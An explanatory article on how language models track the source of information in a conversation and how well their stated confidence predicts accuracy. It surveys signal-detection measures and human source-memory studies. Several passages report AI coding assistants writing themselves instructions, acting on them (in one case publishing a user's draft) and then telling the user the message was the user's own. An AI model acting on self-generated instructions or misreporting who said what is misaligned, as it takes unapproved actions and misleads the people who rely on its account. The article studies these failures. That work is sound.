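# Stated Confidence and Source Memory in Language Models

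## What confidence, accuracy and source memory mean for a language model

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or word fragment), adds one token to the text, and repeats. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. People ask assistants for facts and ask whether a piece of information came from the user, a document, a web search, or the assistant's own earlier reply. Identifying the source is called source attribution. People also ask how sure the assistant is, and they often take a confident answer as a reason to stop checking.

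Suppose a shop owner is planning a delivery service with an assistant. Early on, a calculation requires the number of weekly orders, which the owner has not given, so the assistant guesses 340. Sixty messages later, the owner asks where the 340 came from, and the assistant says it is 95% sure the owner supplied it at the start. The shop may really take about 340 orders a week, but the assistant is wrong about where the figure came from. The 95% is the assistant's confidence about the source, though a hurried reader could easily mistake it for confidence in the figure.

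Dwyer (2026), in *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, for the five worst errors in a draft article. It listed five typos, then wrote itself a message saying the typos were intentional and telling it to publish the draft, which it did. When Dwyer asked about this, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!"

Psychologists call the ability that failed here reality monitoring. It is the ability to tell information received from outside apart from information one generated oneself, such as a remark one heard from a remark one only imagined. It is narrower than source attribution: mixing up two documents is a source error but not a failure of reality monitoring, because both documents came from outside. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, applied the concept to language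 models, drawing on the work of the psychologists Johnson and Raye. They worry that, as in the shop owner's case, a system that cannot tell its own output from the user's words will treat its own mistakes as facts the user provided.

### How a model can know a source

In Johnson and Raye's account, people work out where a memory came from by its qualities. Memories of perceived things tend to have more sensory detail, while memories of imagined things have more traces of the mental work that produced them. A language model has a different kind of record, so it has to work out the origin of what it remembers differently.

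Chatting with a model does not change the model. Each time the user sends a message, the software around the model gives it the whole conversation again as one long text, which the model reads and continues. The model has no other record of the conversation. The text a model can take in at once is its context window. Products that advertise memory across conversations typically save notes and add them to the context window as more text.

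Markers separate the speakers in that long text. Code called the chat template turns the list of messages into one sequence of tokens and starts each message with a marker that shows its role. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the three traditional roles as system (usually the operator's standing instructions), user, and assistant. The sequence ends with a marker that opens an assistant message, which cues the model to write the next reply in that role. Newer templates add roles for the output of tools, such as a search engine or a calculator.

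*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the context as a short-term store that keeps every turn word for word and that the model rereads at every step. All entries have the same form except for the header that gives the role. So the characters "340" are the same whether the owner typed them or the model produced them, and the owner's version has no sensory detail attached to it.

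A model can identify a message's role from its marker, or guess it from content and style, as a reader of an unlabelled transcript would assume a short instruction came from the user. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) treats both methods as imperfect. Guessing from content and style is nearly useless for a bare number. A shop owner would usually supply the shop's weekly orders, so a model guessing from content would wrongly attribute the figure to the owner.

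There is fairly good evidence that models respond to the marker as well as to the words. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. They then added an exact copy of the claim under another role, as a user message, a tool's output or a note in the system's memory, and asked again. The models named and rejected the error more often when the copy carried an outside label, by 23 to 93 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject. Some of that increase may not come from the role, because the comparison condition had no second copy. Chen and colleagues checked this on one model by setting the copy off with plain brackets or tags that named no role, and they attribute part of the effect to the boundary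 and a further part to the role label.

The marker records the role that the software assigned to a message, which may not match its true author. This matters for any experiment on source memory. Li and colleagues use this deliberately by putting the same prepared text into an assistant, a user or a system message, although the model under test need not have written any of it. They argue that this is reasonable because a deployed model has only its context to go by. When the label is false, however, "who wrote this?" has two correct answers, one based on the record and one based on what happened. If software labels a model's own output as the user's, a model that answers "you wrote that" is right about the record but wrong about who wrote the text.

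Dwyer's case may be of this kind. In *Claude mixes up who said what*, a follow-up to the first post, Dwyer (2026) suspected that the harness had labelled internal messages as the user's. The harness is the program that passes messages and tool results to the model and carries out its commands. Readers then reported similar mix-ups with other models and interfaces, which makes a fault in one harness a less complete explanation. Young, on the forum LessWrong, describes Claude Code sending itself messages that began with "Human:" while it was monitoring training runs unattended, and then acting on them. The public reports leave the question open, but an experimenter who controls the labels can settle it, which is a good reason to prefer experiments to anecdotes here.

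### What memory load can mean

People can forget during a delay before a question, but the passage of time alone doesn't change a language model's context window. A conversation that the owner resumes after a week contains the same tokens as before. If the early messages still fit, the window still contains the answer to "who said 340?" A model that doesn't give that answer has failed to find or use text it still has, which is more like misreading a long file than forgetting.

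Memory load therefore has to mean how much a model must keep track of before it is asked the question. It can grow with the amount of text between the item and the question, the number of items whose sources the model has to keep apart, and the length of the whole conversation. Ranjan and colleagues' word-pair experiment varies the first two. In ordinary use, all three tend to grow together. The reports Dwyer collected include a suspicion that the mix-ups happen when a conversation nears the limit of the context window.

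When a conversation exceeds the context window, software may cut the oldest messages or replace them with a summary, which can erase the record of where information came from. For example, if the summary contains only "weekly orders: 340", even careful reading can't reveal who supplied the number.

A model's earlier reasoning can also be lost. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they reply, and Young points out that software commonly discards it once the user sends the next message. In OpenAI's documentation, as Young quotes it, reasoning tokens are dropped while inputs and outputs carry over. Anthropic's documentation describes the same for its older models, but Opus from version 4.5 and Sonnet from version 4.6 keep the reasoning by default. Suppose the reasoning contained "no figure given, assume 340" and the visible reply simply used 340. After the deletion, the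 number is still in an assistant message, but the evidence that it was a guess is gone. In Johnson and Raye's terms, the software has removed the traces of mental work.

Text that stays in the context keeps its errors, and a model's earlier replies can distort its later ones. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes a user who sent OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a link to an economics paper. The model could not open the link and wrote an analysis from other sources. When the user later provided the right paper, by Mian and Sufi, and asked for a summary, the model credited it to Busse, Knittel and Zettelmeyer, who had written a related paper that the first reply had probably drawn on.

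Such errors can occur without memory load. *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a forum post, reports that Claude Opus 5 replies with strange invented text when a user sends little more than "see the below" with nothing below it, and that the model attributes this text to the user's prompt when asked a follow-up question. The conversation is only a few lines long at that point. This is one person's report, but it suggests that a test of memory load needs a comparison without load, so that errors that would have occurred anyway aren't attributed to the delay.

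### Stated confidence and token probability

A language model's confidence can refer to two quantities. Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, such as "I'm fairly certain", "95%", or 5 on a scale from 1 to 6. Token probability is the probability the model computes for each candidate token whenever it generates text. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) calls the first explicit confidence and the second implicit confidence.

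Studies of source questions have measured confidence both from a model's answer probabilities and from its own stated rating. Li and colleagues asked who wrote a message, offered the options "you", "the user" and "the system" under the letters A, B and C, and, for models answering without written reasoning, recorded the probability that the model gave to each letter. Ranjan and colleagues asked the model to rate how sure it was and recorded the rating it wrote. The two measures can differ. For the shop owner's question, a model might give "you supplied it" a probability of 0.55 and "I assumed it" 0.45, and then write that it is 95% sure. Nothing in the way a model works prevents this, since the "95" is also generated text, and the training examples that shaped it include many people sounding certain.

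There are several ways to measure confidence implicitly when the answer is not a single letter. One is to average the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. Steyvers and Peters describe another, in which the model answers first and is then asked separately whether the answer is true. The probability of "true" against "false" is taken as its confidence. Neither method measures belief cleanly. Cacioli (2026) uses the averaged log-probability in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* and calls it a measure of fluency, which reflects how natural the wording is to the model as well as how good the answer is.

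Cacioli cites a finding that when models stated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, more than 78% of the ratings fell on three round numbers, which leaves little room to rank one answer above another. Steyvers and Peters report that measures based on token probabilities usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. But the person in the conversation sees only the text of the reply, and some programs receive only that text. Even if the token probabilities are informative, that doesn't make the sentence "I'm 95% sure" any more reliable.

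### Calibration and sensitivity

Any kind of confidence can be judged on its calibration and its metacognitive sensitivity. Calibration is how closely the level of confidence matches the share of answers that are right, so three quarters of the answers given at 75% confidence should be correct. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates an agent's right answers from its wrong ones. "Metacognition" here means monitoring one's own thinking and regulating it accordingly, though Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) find no agreed definition of it for language models in their survey, *Metacognition in LLMs*. Sensitivity can be measured without one because, as Cacioli notes, it is enough to ask whether a signal distinguishes correct from incorrect answers, without claiming that the model has a second system monitoring the first.

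Cacioli uses two imaginary models to show that a model can be well calibrated without its confidence separating right answers from wrong ones, and the reverse. Model A reports 90% confidence on every question and gets 90% right. Model B reports 95% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, and it gets 80% right. Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the ten errors it makes in a hundred questions, because it reports 90% on those too. Model B is miscalibrated, since its confidence averages 88% against an accuracy of 80%, and the answers it marks 60% are always wrong. But setting aside every answer below, say, 80% confidence would catch all twenty of its errors in a hundred questions without losing any correct answers.

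Which model is better depends on the use. Model A's number is more useful for estimating how many errors to expect in a batch. But it doesn't help in deciding whether to believe a particular answer, such as where the 340 came from, any more than knowing the model's overall accuracy would. Model B's fault is also easier to fix, because a person who has watched it for a while can learn to read 60% as "wrong", whereas relabelling Model A's constant 90% can't show which answers are wrong.

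### The two claims

Ranjan and colleagues make two claims about source memory in language models that need examining separately.

The first claim, that confidence stays high when a source attribution is wrong, has a weak and a strong sense. In the weak sense, a model gives wrong attributions high ratings but may give right ones even higher ratings. That would be overconfidence, and a reader could adjust for it. In the strong sense, the model gives wrong attributions the same ratings as right ones. This is decoupling, the loss of the link between confidence and correctness. Decoupling does not require high confidence. A model that rates every attribution 3 out of 6 is as decoupled as one that always answers 6. Establishing the strong sense therefore requires comparing confidence on wrong and right attributions, because average confidence on errors alone can't show decoupling.

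The second, odder claim is that sensitivity can fall while source discrimination rises. Source discrimination is how well a model tells the two kinds of item apart, leaving aside any habit of preferring one answer. (A model that always answers "the user" gets all of the user's items right but doesn't distinguish them from the others.) If the same evidence produced both the attribution and the confidence in it, better evidence should improve both discrimination and sensitivity. If they moved in opposite directions, that would suggest that confidence depends on something else.

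Suppose, using invented numbers, that a program accepts a model's source attributions only above some confidence cutoff. At first the model gets 60 of 100 attributions right, and the program accepts 40 right ones and 10 wrong ones, so 80% of what it accepts is correct. The model then improves to 80 right out of 100, but it now tends to be more confident when it is wrong. With the same cutoff, the program accepts 30 right attributions and 15 wrong ones, so only 67% of what it accepts is correct. If it ignored confidence and accepted everything, 80% would be correct.

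## How the link between confidence and accuracy is measured

Ranjan and colleagues measure source discrimination with signal detection theory, as psychologists do. Some words come from the experimenters (external items) and some from the model (internal items), and the model later labels each word "internal" or "external". The hit rate, H, is the share of internal items that the model labels internal, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of external items that it labels internal.

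The theory assumes that each item gives the model some amount of evidence that the word was its own. The amounts form two bell curves of equal width, with the curve for external items lower down the scale. The model answers "internal" whenever the evidence passes a cut-off, the criterion. The measure d' (d-prime) is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, and it follows from the two rates:

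d' = z(H) − z(F)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The same two numbers give the criterion:

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

A c of zero means the model has no preference, a negative c means it leans towards "internal", and a positive c means it leans towards "external".

Suppose a model judges 100 internal and 100 external items. It labels 84 of the internal items and 16 of the external ones "internal", so d' is 1 − (−1) = 2, c is 0, and 84% of its answers are right. A second model labels an item "internal" only when the evidence is strong, and does so for 50 internal items and 2 external ones. Since z(0.02) is −2.05, its d' is 2.05 and its c is 1.03. It distinguishes the two kinds of item about as well as the first model, but only 74% of its answers are right.

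Instructions can change the criterion, c. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) warned language models that one of two answers carried a high risk. When OpenAI's GPT-5 had to decide whether a sentence came from speech or writing, its c was −0.13 without a warning, −1.21 with a warning about one answer and 1.00 with a warning about the other. The largest reliable change in its sensitivity, d', on that task was 18%. On another task, a warning changed d' by 41%, so c and d' are less independent in practice than in theory.

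Perfect scores must be corrected because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. Ranjan and colleagues use a standard correction, which in its usual form adds 0.5 to the number of hits and of false alarms and 1 to the number of items of each kind. The correction matters in small samples, and each of their traces (complete simulated sessions) tested only 5 or 10 items of each kind. A flawless model gets a d' of about 2.8 with 5 items of each kind and about 3.4 with 10. Near the top of the range, d' can therefore differ between short and long sessions even when performance is the same.

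### Gamma and type 2 AUC

Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, distinguish type 1 judgments, which are about the world (such as who supplied a word), from type 2 judgments, which are about one's own answer (such as whether it was right). Gamma and type 2 AUC both measure type 2 judgments and can be calculated by pairing every right answer with every wrong one.

Suppose a model answers ten source questions and rates its confidence from 1 to 6. It gets six right and rates all of them 6. Of its four wrong answers, it rates three 6 and one 5. That makes 6 × 4 = 24 pairs. In 6 of them the right answer has the higher rating, in none does the wrong answer, and the other 18 are ties. Write C for the pairs that favour the right answer, D for those that favour the wrong one, and T for the ties:

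gamma = (C − D) / (C + D) = 6/6 = 1

type 2 AUC = (C + T/2) / (C + D + T) = 15/24 = 0.625

Gamma is at its maximum even though the model gave three of its four errors the top rating, because the calculation excludes ties. If the single 5 had gone to a right answer instead, gamma would drop to −1 and type 2 AUC would be 0.42. When a model gives nearly every answer the same rating, a single answer can determine gamma.

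AUC stands for "area under the curve", which is another way to calculate the same number. Fleming and Lau treat each rating in turn as a cut-off between low and high confidence. For each cut-off, they plot the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it, then measure the area under the curve. An area of 0.5 means confidence doesn't separate right from wrong. They prefer this measure to gamma, partly because simulations have shown that a general habit of giving high or low ratings can change gamma, so two equally perceptive people can get different scores.

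If a model gets everything right or everything wrong, there are no pairs to compare, so neither gamma nor type 2 AUC is defined. If its confidence never changes, every pair is a tie. Gamma is then zero divided by zero, but type 2 AUC is exactly 0.5, which correctly indicates that confidence carried no information about accuracy. Ranjan and colleagues nonetheless treat type 2 AUC as undefined in this case and leave such traces out of their averages. If half of the traces in a condition had constant confidence and the other half had a mean type 2 AUC of 0.40, the published mean would be 0.40, while the mean over all of them would be 0.45.

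Gamma was undefined more often. Ranjan and colleagues calculated it separately for internal and external items in each trace, and about 5,190 of the 9,600 values didn't exist. For one version of Google's Gemma 3 model, gamma was never defined for internal items in sessions without feedback, because the model got every internal item wrong in 376 of 400 traces and every one right in the other 24. Each remaining value comes from only 5 or 10 answers, so many are likely to be 1 or −1. Ranjan and colleagues then applied Fisher's transformation, which stretches the ends of the scale and sends 1 and −1 to infinity. The size of an average on the stretched scale depends heavily on the finite number the analyst substitutes for infinity, so the average's direction is more reliable than its size.

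Pooling both kinds of item can also change type 2 AUC. For example, a model might rate every external item 5 and get 9 of 10 right, and rate every internal item 6 and get 6 of 10 right. Its confidence never varies within either kind, but type 2 AUC over all twenty answers is 0.30, because most errors are among the items with the higher rating. A program that had only the ratings would be misled. This happens because the model is too confident about one kind of item, and it doesn't show that the model is more confident whenever it makes a mistake.

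### Why type 2 AUC should rise with d'

In signal detection theory, better evidence should improve discrimination and sensitivity together. Someone who uses their evidence well is more confident the further it lies from the criterion. If the curves for internal and external items coincide, right answers are lucky guesses and lie no further from the criterion than wrong ones. As the curves move apart, more of the wrong answers come from items that fell just on the wrong side of the criterion, while many right answers lie far from it.

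The theory predicts a type 2 AUC of 0.50 when d' is 0, 0.66 when d' is 1, 0.80 when d' is 2 and 0.90 when d' is 3. These values assume an observer with no preference for either answer, equal numbers of the two kinds of item and a finely graded rating scale. An increase in type 2 AUC may therefore reflect only an easier task. A decrease in type 2 AUC as d' rises, which Ranjan and colleagues found in a single model, Llama 3.3, is harder to explain.

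A change in the area may reflect how the model rates its answers, even if the model is no worse at telling which individual answers are right. Fleming and Lau note that the area depends on where the type 1 criterion lies, so a new preference for one answer can change it. If the model starts using fewer points on the confidence scale, the extra ties pull the area towards 0.5. The model can also raise its confidence in one kind of item as a whole, as in the invented example above.

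### Meta-d' and the M-ratio

*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) lists three things that a measure of metacognitive ability should ideally not depend on: how well someone does the task, their preference for one answer, and their general tendency to give high or low confidence ratings. Type 2 AUC does depend on task performance, and meta-d' is an attempt to correct for that.

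Meta-d' is the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings that someone gave. Suppose a model tells sources apart with a d' of 2, but its ratings separate right answers from wrong ones only as well as those of an ideal observer with a d' of 1. Its meta-d' is then 1, and dividing that by its d' of 2 gives an M-ratio of 0.5, meaning that its confidence reflects only half of the evidence behind its answers. In practice, researchers estimate meta-d' by fitting the whole pattern of ratings, taking the criterion into account.

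An M-ratio of 1 means that confidence reflects all the evidence that went into the answers. Liu and colleagues interpret a ratio above 1 as a sign that confidence also reflects additional evidence, which could happen if a model found an earlier message only after answering.

The ratio becomes unstable when d' is small. With a d' of 0.1, an error of 0.1 in meta-d' changes the ratio by 1. Fleming and Lau suggest subtracting d' from meta-d' or taking logarithms, but neither method makes up for missing evidence. This limits the ratio's use for the word-pair experiment, where most models had a d' near zero after a delay without feedback. Meta-d' also cannot be used to identify the reason for a loss, because it falls in the same way whether someone's standard for "very sure" changes from question to question or their confidence is based on noisier evidence.

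Servajean and Servajean report that recent work has also cast doubt on whether the M-ratio is fully independent of task performance and rating habits. They still use it, citing Rahnev's conclusion that it remains a good default.

### Stated confidence in short two-way tasks

Servajean and Servajean measured meta-d' in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-choice tasks. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. Each sentence went into a new conversation, where the model gave its answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5 together. Each model judged 20,000 sentences in the sentiment task, where d' was so high that errors were scarce, and 10,000 in each of the other two. Servajean and Servajean estimated the M-ratio with the method from Fleming's *HMeta-d* (2017).

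| Task | Model | d' | M-ratio | Type 2 AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
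| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

The M-ratios range from a moderate 0.65 to a nearly ideal 0.90, and all are reliably below 1. So when a model answers a short question about a sentence in front of it, its stated confidence can help predict whether the answer is right. This is an important baseline for the experiments on source memory.

The results also support the warning about type 2 AUC. Across the nine rows, it rises and falls with d', with a rank correlation of 0.9. GPT-5's M-ratio hardly changes from task to task, while its type 2 AUC ranges from 0.73 to 0.87. The two measures can also rank results differently. Mistral's model on speech and writing has a higher M-ratio than DeepSeek's on sentiment, but a lower type 2 AUC.

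The M-ratio is a fair measure of how well a model uses its evidence, but it doesn't show how far a user can rely on the model's ratings. For that, the type 2 AUC may matter more. In the missing "the" task, Mistral's M-ratio of 0.69 looks respectable, but its type 2 AUC of 0.55 means that its ratings barely separate right answers from wrong ones. This is mostly because the task was hard for Mistral, though its ratings were probably also too coarse. The models used the full five-point scale only for sentiment, and at its most extreme Mistral used essentially two of the five points.

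### The withdrawn M-ratio results

The M-ratio requires questions with two possible answers. In earlier versions of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli calculated it for four models answering open factual questions, using averaged token log-probabilities as the measure of confidence. The July 2026 version withdraws those results. Open questions have no type 1 hit rate or false-alarm rate because they don't offer a choice between two alternatives. Cacioli had in effect calculated both d' and meta-d' from the same table of confidence against correctness, so their ratio was bound to be close to 1 whatever the model did. The remaining differences between models followed the relative widths of the confidence curves for right and wrong answers, with a rank correlation of 0.95, and so reflected a violation of the assumption that those widths are equal.

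Cacioli replaced the M-ratio with a measure from information theory, the proportion by which knowing a model's confidence reduces the uncertainty about whether its answer is right. This measure works for any kind of question, and using it reversed the result of the earlier comparison between models.

A separate correction, to how answers were marked, changed the comparison again. The marking program had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, because it often failed to recognise a right answer inside a longer sentence. With better marking, Mistral's model fell from first to third of four on the new measure. The previous version had reported that ranking the models by how informative their confidence was gave the exact reverse of their ranking by accuracy. After the correction, this inverse relationship weakened on one set of questions and disappeared on the other.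 Confidence was still useful, as it removed between 15% and 30% of the uncertainty on the first set, and type 2 AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.85.

Source questions are less prone to either problem, because "Internal or external?" has only two possible answers and the experimenter's software records which words it supplied. The exception is an external item that the model copied wrongly. The word it wrote was then partly its own, so neither answer is clearly correct.

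The withdrawal also weakens another result. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, tested one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the same 3,000 trivia questions with its internal numbers stored at two levels of precision. The M-ratio for arts questions went from 0.61, the lowest of four subjects, to 1.54, the highest, and the subjects' M-ratio rankings at the two levels were unrelated. Their ranking by Type 2 AUC was the same at both levels. Cacioli found this after training the model on the subject with the lowest M-ratio, which brought no measurable improvement.

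These questions were also open-ended, so it's unclear what the M-ratios measured, and every d' was below 0.9, where the ratio is unstable. The perfect match in type 2 AUC is also weaker evidence of stability than it sounds, because there were only four subjects and two of them differed by just 0.004 at one level of precision. Even so, the case is a good reason to check d' and meta-d' separately before trusting a change in their ratio.

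### The effect of the response scale

Stated confidence also depends on the rating scale. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence in their answers to questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Cacioli cites this study for the clustering of ratings on three round numbers. On a scale from 0 to 100, no model used more than 28 different numbers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 68% of its answers at 100, and 79% of those were right. GPT-5.2 gave a rating of 95 most often, and 85% of the answers it rated 95 were right.

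Dai and Wang then varied the range of the scale, adding a seventh model when they compared scales with different numbers of points. Every model had a higher M-ratio on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. All seven did worst on the scale from 0 to 5. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 lowered the M-ratio more, to 0.69 for GPT-5.2, because models kept using numbers near the top instead of spreading their ratings over the new range. Even a scale from 0 to 97 slightly lowered the M-ratio of every model tested on it, apparently because models could no longer choose 100.

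Cacioli's objection applies to these M-ratios because Dai and Wang derive both d' and meta-d' from confidence given correctness, and their questions were either open (mathematics) or had four options (general knowledge). The clustering on favourite numbers doesn't depend on the M-ratio calculation. The advantage of the 0–20 scale might depend on it, although calibration was also best on that scale.

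Ranjan and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 6, which has as many points as the 0-to-5 scale on which every model did worst. A finer scale might have revealed somewhat more sensitivity in the word-pair experiment. But the coarse scale lowered scores only moderately in Dai and Wang's results (GPT-5.2 still reached 0.84), and a coarse scale would not cause a model to rate its wrong answers above its right ones.

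## Confident source errors in people

Ranjan and colleagues cite a study in which people were as certain of their wrong source attributions as of their right ones when they had imagined the item themselves. From this they suggest that decoupling under memory load is "a broad feature of source attribution systems". If so, decoupling comes with the task of tracing sources and isn't peculiar to language models. People are often sure of a wrong source, but the suggestion also requires that they be no more confident when they are right.

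### How people infer a source

Johnson and Raye set out their account of reality monitoring in 1981. The dissertation *How does memory self-efficacy affect source memory within a reality monitoring task?* (2020) says that under the later version of the theory, the source monitoring framework, memories contain no source labels. People therefore have to infer the source. They will probably conclude that they heard a remark if they remember the speaker's tone and the room, or that they thought of it themselves if they remember searching for the right words.

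Most of these inferences are quick, but people can also reason about a memory. They can dismiss a vivid memory of a flying pig because pigs don't fly, or become surer of a half-remembered trip when they find the train ticket.

Errors occur when a memory has qualities that are unusual for its origin. In 1988, Johnson and two colleagues had people hear some words from a speaker and imagine others. People who imagined words in the speaker's voice were more likely to claim later that they had heard them than people who imagined them in their own voice. An idea that comes to mind without effort can cause the same confusion, because it leaves few traces of mental work. People also tend to mistake imagined things for perceived ones more often than the reverse, which psychologists call an externalising bias.

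This account explains why people can be confident about a wrong source. The imagined voice both leads to the wrong answer and makes the person sure of it. But the account doesn't predict that confidence will be unrelated to accuracy. As long as rich detail usually comes from perception, people whose confidence rises with the detail they remember will be right more often when they are confident. Research on memory in general fits that prediction. *Predicting Accuracy in Eyewitness Testimonies With Memory Retrieval Effort and Confidence* describes a consistent but imperfect positive relationship between confidence and accuracy.

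### Confidence borrowed from the item

Psychologists distinguish memory for an item, such as a claim, from memory for its source, such as who made it. *Boosting confidence without boosting performance* (Sanders, Cowell and colleagues, 2022) exam​ined whether remembering an item better makes people surer of its source. Starns and Ksander had tested this in 2016 by showing some words again with different pictures. Their participants made more high-confidence errors, but the extra pictures also damaged their memory for the original source, which made the result hard to interpret.

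Sanders and colleagues had university students study 120 words, each shown with one of two pictures, a face or a country scene. To strengthen memory for half of the words without adding new pictures, they also presented those words alone in a recall exercise, where the students typed each word when given its first letter. This practice came before the word appeared with its picture in the first experiment and afterwards in the second. The students then took a recognition test and rated the source of each word on a six-point scale from "definitely face" to "definitely scene".

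| Experiment | Words | Source d' | "Definitely" when right | "Definitely" when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (36 students) | Unpractised | 0.98 | 57% | 34% |
| | Practised | 0.84 | 55% | 40% |
| Second (34 students) | Unpractised | 0.88 | 55% | 29% |
| | Practised | 0.81 | 59% | 40% |

The second experiment is the cleaner test, because practice greatly improved recognition of the words, raising d' from 1.95 to 2.93, but had no statistically reliable effect on source discrimination. The students also became more willing to say "definitely" about the source, especially when they were wrong.

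About 65% of the students' source answers were right, with or without practice. Practice produced more "definitely" answers, but they were somewhat less reliable. By a rough calculation from the averages, about 73% of "definitely" answers were right for practised words, compared with 78% for unpractised ones.

Sanders and colleagues think people lower their standard for a confident source answer when they remember the item well. Answers about words the students had never studied support this. These words had no source to remember, but when students in the second experiment were sure they recognised one, they gave it a "definite" source 48% of the time, compared with 11% when they were less sure. In the shop owner's conversation, the figure of 340 might come up again in discussions of vans, staff and fuel. The owner would then remember the number very well, and could mistake that for remembering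 where it came from.

These results are good evidence that something other than the source can raise confidence in the source, but they don't show decoupling. Across both kinds of word in the second experiment, the students said "definitely" for 57% of their right answers and 34% of their wrong ones, so their confidence was still a fair amount of help in telling right answers from wrong ones. The experiments also didn't test reality monitoring, since both pictures came from outside the students' minds.

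Fluency, the ease with which something is processed, can mislead people in a similar way. Huang and Shanks (2021), in *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information*, describe an experiment by Kurilla in which a word flashed up just before the test, making it easier to process. People were then more likely to say they had studied the word in the font now shown, whether or not they had.

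But Huang and Shanks also found that fluency can accompany accurate source memory. In their experiments, words gradually became visible, and participants pressed a button as soon as they could identify each one. They identified a word faster when they also remembered its source correctly. Kurilla created the fluency artificially, whereas Huang and Shanks measured fluency that was already there. A cue that usually helps can still mislead people when something unrelated to the source produces it.

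Even when people's confidence is a poor guide to the source of a memory, they may have better information that a confidence rating leaves out. In a doctoral thesis, Williams (2011) compared confidence ratings with reports of what remembering felt like, such as whether people remembered an item or just found it familiar. The reports were more sensitive to source accuracy than the ratings were.

### The human word-pair study

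Ranjan and colleagues took their word pairs from a 2024 human study, but they hide the reference for double-blind review. Researchers usually do this with their own earlier work, so Ranjan and Odegaard probably wrote it. The two also presented research on human reality monitoring at a conference that year. The preprint summarises the human study in a few sentences and gives no numbers for its findings on confidence.

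The pairs came from 36 Deese-Roediger-McDermott lists, which psychologists use to produce false memories. A typical list contains words such as "bed", "rest" and "dream", and people later remember seeing "sleep", which wasn't there. Such materials make reality monitoring hard for people because a related word comes to mind easily. Imagining it leaves little memory of effort, so by Johnson and Raye's account it should seem to have come from outside. The participants showed an externalising bias, consistent with this account. Relatedness had at most a negligible effect on the language models' source accuracy, so these materials don't create the same difficulty for models as for people.

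The human study found equal certainty only for imagined items. Participants' confidence was a better guide to accuracy for perceived items, so the study doesn't show that confidence was unrelated to accuracy across the whole task. Without numbers, it's impossible to tell whether the study ruled out a useful difference for imagined items or failed to detect one. The suggestion about memory load needs a comparison between lighter and heavier loads. Ranjan and colleagues write that delay affects people's calibration, but they don't say by how much.

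Other evidence that people lack insight into this kind of error comes from a task with no delay. In *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024) studied people who mistook something they were imagining for something they were seeing during a detection task. The participants' confidence ratings didn't separate the two. This result is closer to the strong sense of decoupling than the results from Sanders and colleagues. But the participants confused imagination with perception as it happened, so the result can't show that memory load causes the problem.

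*Reality Monitoring, Fast and Slow* (Ranjan and Odegaard, 2024), a conference abstract, reports that feedback on accuracy improved people's identification of imagined memories and their metacognitive judgments about them. In Llama 3.3, by contrast, source discrimination rose with feedback while sensitivity fell. The comparison is loose because the other group of people received feedback on their speed, which may have encouraged them to answer carelessly. Even so, if people's confidence about imagined items can improve with feedback, equal certainty for right and wrong answers isn't a fixed limit of human source memory.

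Discrimination and sensitivity can dissociate in people too. *Deficits in memory metacognitive efficiency in late adulthood* (2024) reports that older adults had less insight into their false alarms than their poorer discrimination could explain. But both abilities were worse in the older adults, so this dissociation is weaker than the one in Llama 3.3.

### Remembering what one made with AI

People also have to remember which parts of their work came from a chatbot. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested this in 184 people after about a week. In the first session, each participant came up with five ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean, and had a chatbot for half of the problems. They then wrote a sentence about each of the 40 ideas, using the chatbot for some of them, so they could have used AI for the idea, the sentence, both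 or neither.

A week later, the participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they hadn't worked on. For each one they recognised, they said whether they had produced the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI. They also rated their confidence.

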